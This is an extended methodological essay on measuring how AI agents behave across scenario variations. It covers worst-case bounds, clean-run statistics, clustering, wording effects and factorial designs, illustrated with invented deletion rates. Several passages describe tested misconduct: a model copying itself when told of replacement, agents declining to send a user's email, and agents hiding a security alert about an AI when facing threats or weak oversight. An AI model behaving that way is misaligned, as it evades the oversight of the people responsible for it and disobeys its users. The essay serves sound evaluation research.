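Replacing a stated detail produces a different scenario. The agent may well behave differently if the project ended last month instead of four years ago, but that is not evidence against a claim about a project that ended four years ago.

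An edit can also change the question. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare two ways of telling a model that it will be replaced. The first is a short description that states the opportunity to escape and ends "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?" The second is an agent's raw input, in which the news is in an email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The model is told to decide in the first, but in the second the agent would have to notice that there was a decision to make. They argue that answers to the first are unlikely to represent behaviour in the second, though they call their case preliminary.

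An added instruction is harder to classify. "Ask the owner before you delete anything" is an enrichment by the definition, because it contradicts nothing in the folder scenario. But it changes the test from what the agent does by default to whether it follows a rule. A dispute over shutdown experiments is about clarified instructions of this kind. The evaluator has to say whether the claim is about default behaviour or rule-following.

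### Who decides what is admissible

The definition doesn't specify which enrichments to admit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that questionnaires about hypothetical scenarios rely on the assumption that behaviour generalises "across relevant real-world situations", but most of the difficulty is in deciding which situations are relevant. If the evaluator admits too few enrichments, the claim can't fail. Admitting everything the text doesn't rule out makes nearly every claim fail, because the owner might have ordered the folder's removal that morning, or the agent might have received a message that persuaded it to delete the folder.

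The second mistake is more tempting. An evaluator who expected a cautious agent might find the 60% case and then decide that a firm with a backup and an unreachable owner is unrealistic. The worst case would drop to 10% without any change in the agent. The econometrician Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lists a similar practice, choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, among the sources of what he calls incredible certitude. He also criticises researchers who can't credibly estimate the quantity that matters and so switch to one they can estimate. An evaluator who drops every case with an unreachable owner might likewise end up with a very accurate claim that covers only offices where the owner can always be reached.

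An evaluator can reasonably exclude some cases. "When the owner is reachable, the agent deletes without asking in at most 10% of runs" is a good claim, as long as others keep the restriction when they repeat it. The evaluator can also decide which cases to exclude before the first run, give a reason for each exclusion that doesn't depend on the result, and publish the rates for the excluded cases.

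Someone else could draw up the set of cases. The developer knows the agent but has an interest in the outcome, while the firm that will use the agent knows how often its staff are away. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research group, asks laboratories to register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, and calls for independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design suits the claim. These measures would let two people who disagree about a verdict find the case they disagree on, though they wouldn't settle which cases are relevant.

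### When nobody knows the weights

The equal weights were chosen for convenience. Without any information about the weights, the average deletion rate could be anything from 2% to 60%. A million more runs in each case wouldn't narrow that range, because the agent's behaviour doesn't show how many firms lack a backup.

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. He recommends starting with the weakest assumptions, reporting the range they allow, and then showing how each stronger assumption narrows it.

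| What the evaluator assumes about the cases | Possible average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% to 60% |
| At most a tenth have a backup and an unreachable owner | 2% to 15% |
| 80% have a backup and 90% a reachable owner | 8.7% to 13.4% |
| The same, and the two are independent | 12.5% |

The 15% comes from putting a tenth of the weight on the 60% case and the rest on the next highest, 10%, since 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. In the third row, the evaluator knows how common each detail is but not how often they coincide. If every unreachable owner works at a firm with a backup, the average is 13.4%, and if none does, it is 8.7%. The single number in the last row depends on an assumption that may well be false, because firms too disorganised to keep a backup may also be the ones that lose track of a folder's owner. In general, an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger, which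 Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

The same method works for enrichments that nobody has tested. Suppose the tested cases carry 90% of the weight and their average rate is 12%. The remaining cases could have any rate from zero to 100%, so the overall average lies between 10.8% and 20.8%. The width of this interval equals the untested weight. In Manski's treatment of surveys, it likewise equals the share of people whose answers are missing. Assuming that the untested cases resemble the tested ones would give an overall average of 12%, but this assumption is hard to defend unless the tested cases were chosen at random.

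People often complain that such bounds are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, recounts that the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data and gave them up because they were often very conservative. The complaint is fair for the first row of the table, but the evaluator can still learn from that row what to find out next, which is how often folder owners are out of reach in firms that have backups. Finding that out takes a survey of firms.

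The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes related models of belief, which represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. It compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise view. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, every member gives red a probability of one-third, but their probabilities for blue range from zero to two-thirds. In the folder case, each member would hold one set of weights, and the lowest and highest of their averages would be the evaluator's bounds.

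The entry also distinguishes cases where the correct probability is unknown from cases where no single probability is correct. The share of a software company's existing customers who have backups is a fact that someone could look up. For an agent that nobody has deployed yet, there may be no such fact, in which case the range is the evaluator's final answer.

### How the claim determines the evidence

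One case is enough to show that the agent can delete the folder without asking, as long as the scenario was admissible and the agent itself did the deleting. Runs in which it doesn't do this are hardly evidence against the claim because, as Kaur points out, a system that does something extremely rarely will produce nearly the same clean record as one that can't do it.

To conclude that "the agent rarely deletes the folder without asking", we need to test enrichments that together carry most of the probability weight. If the tested enrichments carry 99% of the weight and the agent deletes the folder without asking in 1% of those cases on average, its overall rate is at most about 2%, however badly it behaves in the rest. But if "rarely" has to hold in every firm, the untested 1% still matters, because it could include firms where the agent often deletes the folder without asking.

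A comparison between two agents holds up only if their order stays the same when the weights change. Suppose a second agent deletes without asking in 15% of runs with a backup and a reachable owner, 30% with a backup and an unreachable owner, 4% with no backup and a reachable owner, and 8% with neither. With equal weights, the first agent looks worse, at 19.25% against 14.25%. With the weights in the last row of the table above, the second looks worse, at 14.1% against 12.5%. If one agent had the higher rate in all four cases, the evaluator could call it worse without knowing the weights.

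Real benchmarks have the same difficulty. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found that some scenarios were disproportionately hard for one model compared with another. Giving both systems identical scenarios still makes a comparison more precise, because differences between scenarios that affect both systems equally cancel out. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, gained precision this way by giving every model every prompt.

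### What a clean record shows

Suppose that in 300 runs of one text, the agent never deletes the folder without asking. If the true rate were p, the chance of 300 independent clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is about 4.9%, so a clean record would be surprising if the true rate were above 1%. In general, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations without complications.

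The 95% bound of 1% applies only to the text that the evaluator ran. Three hundred clean runs in which the owner sits at the next desk give no upper bound for runs in which the owner is away. Kaur makes the same point about tests in general. Without an assumption that links the test inputs to real use, a clean result gives no upper bound on the rate of harm in real use, because the harm could be concentrated in inputs that the test almost never includes.

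If the evaluator splits the 300 runs equally among four enrichments and every run is clean, the bound on the equally weighted average is still 1%. But each enrichment has had only 75 runs, so the bound on the worst of the four is 4%. Lowering that to 1% would take 1,200 clean runs in total.

Very rare behaviour takes many test prompts to rule out. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would produce no harmful output in a 520-prompt test 59.4% of the time, and that getting this below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) builds on an older method that estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common steps. For example, if an agent drafts a delete command in 5% of runs, and 2% of runs restarted from that point go on to delete without asking, the estimate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. This works only if the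 evaluator has identified the steps that lead to the behaviour.

The bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can distort later calculations. An evaluator who assigned a 1% probability to each of 100 harmful acts and added them up would predict one harmful act per session from a system that had never committed any. They recommend starting from an explicit prior probability that uses everything already known. For a new kind of agent, though, people may disagree more about the prior than about anything the test could show.

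### More runs or more scenarios

Twenty runs of one scenario share the same backup, absent owner and wording, so they aren't independent evidence about scenarios in general. The intra-class correlation ρ measures this dependence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. Here each scenario is a cluster of runs. ρ is 0 if the system shows the behaviour at the same rate in every scenario, and 1 if it always shows it in some scenarios and never in the others. For the four folder cases with equal weights, the variance between cases is 0.056 and the total is 0.155, so ρ is about 0.36.

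With m runs per scenario, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. The survey statistician Kish introduced this factor, called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective number of independent observations. If ρ = 0.5, 50 scenarios with 20 runs each have a design effect of 10.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent observations. Running one scenario 1,000 times gives a design effect of 500.5 and the equivalent of only about two. In general, repeating a single scenario can never give the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent observations.

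Even the figure of two assumes that the scenario was chosen at random. An evaluator with a single scenario also can't estimate ρ from the 1,000 runs, because they show only how the system's behaviour varies within that scenario. The evaluator therefore can't know whether the runs count as two independent observations or nearly a thousand.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's own notes, found a ρ of 0.077 with ten runs per fact, which gives a design effect of only 1.69. In *Who Gets Named*, ρ was 0.258, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times and found values from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, which makes ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent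 ones. These studies measured different things, and none gives a value that an evaluator of file-managing agents could use.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows how misleading a single scenario can be. It tested whether Jev, an AI decision model, would wrongly judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of all responses, but it was always wrong in nine scenarios and always right in eleven. A test using only one of those twenty scenarios would have found Jev perfectly consistent, with narrow error bars because of the 500 responses. The published figures imply that the correlation between responses to the same scenario (ρ) was at least 0.73, so the 15,000 responses were worth no more than about 41 independent ones.

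Repeated runs are still useful for measuring the rate in each enrichment, which a worst-case claim requires, and they sacrifice little precision where ρ is low. *EVA-Bench* reports that the choice of scenario was not the dominant source of variation in its results. But for estimating an average over many situations, new scenarios usually add more precision than repeated runs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used 25 scripts with two runs each to estimate how often a model takes a given action. At ρ = 0.5, that design would be as precise as about 33 independent observations, while 50 runs of one script would be only as precise as about two.

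Clustering also weakens the evidence from clean runs. Suppose 300 clean runs come from 15 scenarios with 20 runs each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of runs is about 29, and using it in the rule of three would raise the bound from 1% to about 10%. Kaur calls this substitution a rough heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario's rate is drawn from a common distribution. That model gives a bound of about 5.5% here. Both methods need a value of ρ from other data, because runs that are all clean have no variation from which to estimate it.

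### Sampling enrichments and searching for the worst one

An evaluator who can't run every admissible enrichment can draw some at random, in proportion to their weights. If the agent never deletes without asking in 300 such enrichments, with one run each, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its average rate of doing so across the whole declared set, including the enrichments that weren't drawn. A low average is weak evidence about the worst case. Twenty random draws have an 82% chance of missing a case that carries 1% of the weight, even if the agent deletes the folder every time in that case.

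Alternatively, the evaluator can deliberately search for details that make bad behaviour more likely, trying a backup, then an absent owner, then an impatient employee, and keeping whatever raises the rate. If the search finds the 60% case, the worst-case rate is at least 60%, and no claim of a lower rate is robust over a set of scenarios that includes that case. The search doesn't show how common the case is, and the share of attempts that succeed depends as much on the evaluator's skill as on the agent's behaviour.

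A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. How much a failed campaign lowers the odds that the system is bad depends on how often such a campaign would succeed against a bad system and against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of nine. If they are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. To estimate the first rate, the evaluator needs to test whether the searchers can find the fault in a system known to have it, such as an agent deliberately trained to delete folders when their owners are away.

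If only a few details are open, it may be possible to test every combination. Six details with two settings each make 64 enrichments. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) does the reverse, removing critical pieces of evidence from a task in every possible combination and recording how many have to go before the agent first acts unsafely. Even if an agent never fails, the result covers only the evidence on the list. The benchmark scores legitimate completion separately, so an agent can't earn a good overall result by doing nothing.

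An evaluator can be misled by searching for a version of a scenario that produces a behaviour and then treating the results as a random sample. Suppose 40 versions all have a true rate of 5%, and the evaluator runs each 20 times. There is a 96% chance that at least one will show a rate of 15% or more by luck. If the evaluator then deletes a threat to the agent from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall, and the threat will seem to have caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. Their first test settings typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to modify the settings until some appeared before they could use regression to estimate how individual details affect it. To limit the bias, they tried each modification on randomly drawn combinations of details and randomly chosen models, and favoured changes that raised the average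 rate over those that worked in one promising version. An evaluator with only one such version can at least discard the runs that led to its selection and measure the rate again with new ones.

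## Testing the effect of one added detail

An evaluator who finds that deletion rates differ between enrichments will usually want to know which detail caused the difference. The basic experiment is to write two versions of the scenario that differ in one detail, run each many times and compare the rates. Suppose the agent deletes the old project folder in 30% of 200 runs on the original text, and in 48% of 200 runs once the text adds "A nightly backup covers the whole drive". The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 27, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

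The 18-point rise in the deletion rate may have causes other than the backup itself. The added sentence may also have changed what the agent assumes about the owner or the firm, and almost any change to a prompt can change the rate, whatever the new words mean.

The evaluator also has to choose what to compare the backup sentence with. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes passive control groups, which receive no information, from active ones, which receive different information. The original text, which lacks the backup sentence, is a passive control. Comparing it with the backup version combines the effect of learning that a backup exists with the effect of mentioning backups at all, which might remind the agent that deletions can go wrong. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) discusses such attention effects in surveys that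 give a detail only to the treated group. If one version says that a nightly backup covers the drive and the other says that none does, both mention backups and they differ only in whether the drive has one.

### What a model infers from a changed price

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied models that simulate grocery shoppers. They tested 40 products at eleven prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Each prompt stated one price and didn't mention an experiment, because researchers usually keep human participants "blind" in the same way. In separate prompts, they left blanks for GPT-4o-mini to fill in. When the stated price was higher, the model said the shopper had paid more last time, even though raising today's price can't change a past one. It also gave a higher price for a competing brand and a longer time until the product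 expired.

They then asked the model whether the shopper would buy the product, and asked 1,000 people a similar question. As the price rose, the people bought less, while the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, even with the zero price left out. A model that takes a low price as a sign of stale goods would produce a pattern like this, though the study doesn't attribute the pattern to any one inference.

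Gui and Toubia blame the prompt, which can be read as either of two questions. The first is what the shopper would do if somebody set the price at $4 and changed nothing else, written P(Y | do(D)), where Y is the purchase and D the price. The second is what shoppers do when the price happens to be $4, written P(Y | D), in which case the shop and the rival prices will tend to be different too. The two questions have different answers, so no model can get both right from the same prompt. Models learn mostly from records of prices that nobody randomised, so they may well answer the second question.

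In the simplest case, Y = βD + U, where β is the effect of D and U is everything else that affects Y. Comparing outcomes across values of D then gives β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D), which equals β only if U doesn't vary with D.

In the folder scenario, the extra term could account for the entire 18 points. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 50% of the runs in which it treats the folder as abandoned and in 10% of the others, whether or not there is a backup. With the original text, it treats the folder as abandoned in half the runs, so the overall deletion rate is 30%. A firm with nightly backups sounds orderly, and an orderly firm would have moved anything important out of an old folder. If the backup sentence leads the agent to treat the folder as abandoned in 95% of runs, the deletion rate rises to 48%, even though the backup itself has no effect. The agent may also read the sentence as permission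 to delete, because people seldom mention a backup for no reason.

### Why stating more details can backfire

Stating the other details too can help, but it can also give one of them too much weight. When Gui and Toubia specified each shopper's age, income and other demographic facts, the simulated demand curve improved but didn't fully match the human one. They then also told 500 simulated Coca-Cola shoppers that a rival product cost $8.26. The shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it if it cost more. Stating the rival's price had made it the deciding factor, though real shoppers often care about other things or don't know that price.

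When researchers adjust survey data for income, they do it after people have answered, so the adjustment can't affect the answers. A detail added to a prompt is present while the model produces its answer, so it can change how the model decides. Psychologists use the term focalism for giving too much weight to whatever a question brings into focus.

In another test, Gui and Toubia described real survey participants to the model in twelve stages, adding more details each time, and compared the predicted purchase rates with the actual ones. With 14 demographic facts, the average error was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut it to 0.097, but the error then rose to 0.203 with 25 details and ended at 0.193 with 30. They suggest that focalism may explain the rise. But they added the details in only one order, so the rise may have come from the particular details added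 late rather than the number of details.

The paper's own remedy, called unblinding, is to tell the model about the experiment. The new prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. But the comparison has a flaw of the kind the paper warns about. The unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

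*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that unblinding, or describing the experiment to the model, can also alter the psychological process the model is supposed to simulate. People seem fairly resistant to this effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants, and telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find didn't change the treatment effects. For models, researchers can measure the effect by running each task with and without the description. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses this design, naming a classic psychology experiment in one prompt and presenting the same task as a routine exercise in another.

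### From simulated shoppers to the system under test

Gui and Toubia write about simulated people, and only part of their argument applies to a test of the system itself. Their shopper exists only in the prompt, so changing the price can also change his implied past. The agent in the folder test exists outside the prompt, as a trained model that is the same in both versions. But the firm, the folder and its owner exist only in the scenario, as the grocery store did, so an added sentence can change what the agent assumes about them.

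People who answer for themselves make the same kind of inference. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) described a country that was developing nuclear weapons to about 3,000 Americans, and varied whether it was a democracy. In the basic version of the story, participants who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten background features the researchers asked about. The experiment therefore clearly lacked information equivalence, which requires that changing the detail of interest leaves beliefs about the background unchanged.

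Evidence also comes from models that aren't simulating anyone. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without indirect cues to the user's demographic group. The cues often shifted the models' recommendations, even though users never stated their group.

Gui and Toubia could compare their results with a human survey, but the folder test has no such benchmark because the evaluator wants to know how the agent itself behaves. If the agent deletes more often because a backup makes the firm look orderly, that is still how it behaves on that text. The evaluator can therefore say that the agent deletes more often when it reads that there is a backup, whatever the reason. But if the whole effect comes from assumptions about the owner, it is false that a backup makes the agent delete more often,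 other things being equal. A firm considering installing a backup needs to know the effect with other things equal, because the new backup wouldn't change who needs the folder.

Unblinding is a poor remedy here because it can change the agent's behaviour. If an agent reads that its firm's backup was randomised for an experiment, it learns that it is in a test and may behave differently for that reason alone. By contrast, a model can forecast what shoppers would do while knowing that it is making a forecast.

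Dafoe and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps participants blind, called an embedded natural experiment, in which the story includes a chance event. In their example, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army seizes power, and in the other he survives and the country stays democratic. Since luck decided the outcome, participants should infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion. This method reduced the differences in background beliefs more than stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength did.

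An evaluator could write that the architecture firm is trying out a backup service on five of its ten drives, chosen by lot, with one version of the scenario saying that this drive was chosen and another saying that it wasn't. Giving the numbers is meant to keep the AI from inferring them from the result of the draw. In another survey, participants read about a hypothetical employer that allotted childcare places by lottery and were told whether they had won one. The two groups still differed in some of their beliefs, possibly because those told they had won assumed that there were more places. Even with the numbers given, the result strictly applies only to firms running such a trial, and the lottery draws attention to the backup and could look contrived.

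### Any rewording can move the rate

Even if the backup sentence changed none of the agent's other assumptions, its wording could affect the deletion rate. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Compared to What?* with two ideas from causal inference. An evaluator has to choose words to add a backup to a scenario, so every edit is a compound treatment that combines the fact with a particular wording. "The effect of a backup" is well defined only if every way of stating that there is one would have the same effect. This assumption, called treatment variation irrelevance, often fails for language models.

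Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure is little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but an effect of 1.4 percentage points is much smaller than one of 7.4.

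Each paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of altered answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing an edit with a much heavier paraphrase would therefore make its effect look too small, and a much lighter one would make it look too large. To avoid this, they measured how much of each text the edit had changed and had another model write a paraphrase that changed about as much. This worked well for small edits, but when an edit rewrote most of the text, the paraphrases often changed too little.

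They then tested the difference within each prompt. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the version with the edit of interest and p″ the neutral paraphrase, and let d measure how far the model's answer probabilities move between two prompts. For each prompt they calculated

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

and tested whether the average Δ was above zero. Because both edits start from the same prompt, differences between prompts largely cancel out.

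With this method, Yang and colleagues re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset used to argue that models are sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three medical decisions, five measures and two models. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all involving the smaller model and edits that added colourful language. No gender edit had a significant effect. Of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the unchanged prompt would explain, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than a paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the difference between these results. The confidence interval of 9 to 27 points for the folder also allows only for variation between repeated runs, so it may be far too narrow.

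The method can still detect real effects. Using professional biographies from the Bias-in-Bios collection, Yang and colleagues asked two models whether a person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words so that the person became a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. For the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for such a small shift to change its answer. But the shift was consistently in one direction, so the bias was clear across 4,472 biographies.

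The direction of a change matters for the negative results too. Most of the MedPerturb tests measured whether an edit changed the answers more than a paraphrase did, and ignored the direction of the change. Suppose paraphrases raise the deletion rate by 10 points in half of a set of scenarios and lower it by 10 in the others, while a sentence mentioning a backup raises it by 10 in all of them. The average size of the change is the same, but only the backup sentence changes the overall rate. An evaluator who expects backups to encourage deletion should therefore compare signed changes.

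A non-significant result also doesn't prove that a detail has no effect. Yang and colleagues point out that their medical datasets were small and that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too demanding.

### A procedure for the project folder

To measure the effect of the backup itself, an evaluator can combine these ideas. They can start by writing several versions of the backup sentence, such as "A nightly backup covers the whole drive" and "The firm copies the entire drive every night", and putting them in different places in the scenario. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends crossing the change of interest with variations that shouldn't matter, and *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) ran every item in 30 prompt variants. Five variants are enough to illustrate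 the calculation.

Each backup sentence needs a neutral edit that adds about the same amount of text in the same place, such as "The meeting room has a new table". Even a sentence like this can carry information. Yang and colleagues added neutral sentences to their medical cases, including one about a family member coming to the appointment, which might make an illness sound more serious. Using a different neutral sentence in each pair reduces the risk that one bad choice distorts the result.

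Here are invented deletion rates, based on 1,000 runs for each entry and a different wording in each row.

| Position of the added sentence | Backup sentence | Neutral sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | 41% | 26% | 15 points |
| End of the system prompt | 45% | 33% | 12 points |
| A notes file on the drive | 48% | 31% | 17 points |
| Start of the employee's message | 52% | 39% | 13 points |
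| End of the employee's message | 54% | 36% | 18 points |
| Average | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

The neutral sentences alone raised the average rate from 30% to 33%, so 3 of the original 18 points had nothing to do with backups. The paired differences give a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 18 points. Some positions raise the rate whatever the sentence says, so ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about 8 to 22 points. Both calculations treat the five pairs as a random sample of possible wordings. They aren't, so a very different wording could have a different effect.

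The neutral sentences show the general effect of added text, but not whether the backup sentence also changed the agent's other assumptions. To find that out, the evaluator needs to ask about the background, as Dafoe and colleagues did. The best questions are about facts that a backup wouldn't actually change, but that the agent might infer from hearing about one and that could affect its decision to delete. One example is whether anybody still needs the folder.

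Suppose the model puts the chance that somebody still needs the folder at 40% after a neutral sentence and 22% after a backup sentence. The evaluator can add "Nobody has opened the folder since the project ended" to every version and repeat the comparison. If the apparent effect of the backup falls from 15 points to 5, much of it probably came from the assumption about whether somebody still needs the folder. The new sentence might also be too prominent, like the rival's price in the Coca-Cola test, so the evaluator should report the results with and without it. Testing several such details together requires a design with many factors, which the next section covers.

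### Does asking about assumptions change the case?

One objection is that asking about the folder's owner also adds a detail. An agent that has just estimated whether anyone needs the folder may be more careful with it. If the question comes after the deletion, the agent may give an answer that fits what it has already done.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by asking a separate copy of the model that has received the same text but hasn't acted. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) does this to find out whether models can recognise an experiment from its instructions. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, use two kinds of question that would suit the folder scenario. They ask the model for the three most likely descriptions of the user, and for scores from 0 to 1 on fixed statements, such as that the user is seeking validation.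 The open question can bring up assumptions the evaluator hadn't thought of, while the scores are easier to compare between versions.

Separate copies protect the measured runs, but their answers may not describe what happens in those runs. A model filling in last month's price may invent a number that would have played no part in its decision to buy. Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that such answers can be informative. They used the assumptions that models stated to find related patterns inside the models, and changing those patterns changed how much the models flattered users. However, their study was about sycophancy. A later section covers what probing can show about beliefs.

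The evaluator can also read the agent's chain of thought, which doesn't require asking an extra question. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses the reasoning that simulated participants write before they respond to find unintended readings of a study's materials. If an agent writes "there's a backup, so the owner must have approved this", the evaluator learns about that assumption without altering the run. An agent that doesn't mention the owner may still be assuming something about him.

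The evaluator can also test a suspected assumption without asking the model about it, by specifying the detail in both versions, as with the sentence about who last opened the folder. If the backup still makes a difference of 15 points when both versions specify that nobody needs the folder, and again when both specify that somebody does, then a changed assumption about who needs it is unlikely to explain the result, regardless of the model's answer when asked.

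## Varying many details at once

An evaluator who suspects that several details matter can test them all at once with a factorial design, in which every run gets a random combination of details. Suppose the folder scenario can mention a backup, a reachable owner and an impatient employee, and three independent coin tosses determine which of these appear in each of 800 runs. About 400 runs then mention the backup and 400 don't. Because the tosses are independent, the other two details are about equally common in both groups, so the difference in deletion rates estimates the effect of mentioning the backup. The same 800 runs also estimate the effects of the owner and the employee. Testing each detail in a separate experiment with equal precision would take 2,400 runs in total.

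The UK AI Security Institute study by Järviniemi and colleagues used this design in 628,653 runs on 23 models from four companies. In one of its eleven settings, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send it. In another, a spam filter can classify an internal security alert about an AI as spam, and the unsanctioned behaviour is hiding the alert. Another model, GPT-5, read each run and judged whether the behaviour had occurred, using a written description specific to that setting.

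### Twelve factors

Four of the settings vary all twelve of the factors below, and the other seven leave out between one and three of them.

| Factor | What changes | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | 2 |
| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' aims conflict with the AI's goal | 2 |
| Threat | Whether the AI faces replacement, something milder or nothing | 3 |
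| Oversight | Whether a person will review the AI's actions | 2 |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything | 2 |
| Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the chain of thought | 8 |
| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Instruction on misalignment | From "be creative" to a ban on misaligned acts | 5 |
| Independence | From acting alone to deferring to humans | 5 |
| Reasoning instruction | How the AI should think before it acts | 6 |
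| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | 2 |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 |
| Reasoning tag | The label that marks off the chain of thought | 8 |

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources. These factors change whether acting against people's wishes would serve the AI's goal. The other six should not affect this, although some of them involve direct instructions to the model about how to behave. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division as a judgement call.

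The versions in the table combine in about 7.4 million ways, so nobody could test every combination, even in one setting. The researchers drew combinations at random and used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor.

### Odds ratios

The statistical model is a logistic regression. For a given AI model in a given setting, the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

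Here b is a baseline for that model and setting, F₁ to F₁₂ are the versions of the twelve factors in the run, and each c is the amount that a version adds or subtracts. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a logistic regression, changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio, whichever versions of the other factors are in the run.

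An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, but how much the rate changes depends on where it started. A rate of 5% rises to about 9.5%, 50% to about 67%, and 96% to about 98%. The same change in percentage points can also correspond to very different odds ratios. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. In the folder scenario, the rise from 30% to 48% after the backup sentence gives an odds ratio of about 2.2.

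UK AISI's summary of its own study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, explains an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. This is a good approximation for rare behaviour, since an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 5% rate to about 7.3%. But it raises a 50% rate to only 60%, and several models in the study had rates that high in some settings.

### How much of the behaviour is strategic

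To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the regression four times for each model, using only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all twelve, and none. They scored each fit by its log-likelihood. This is the sum, over all runs, of the logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to what actually happened, so a value closer to zero means better predictions. If the four log-likelihoods are A, B, C and D, then A′ = A − D, B′ = B − D and C′ = C − D are the improvements over using no factors. The strategic share is

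(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

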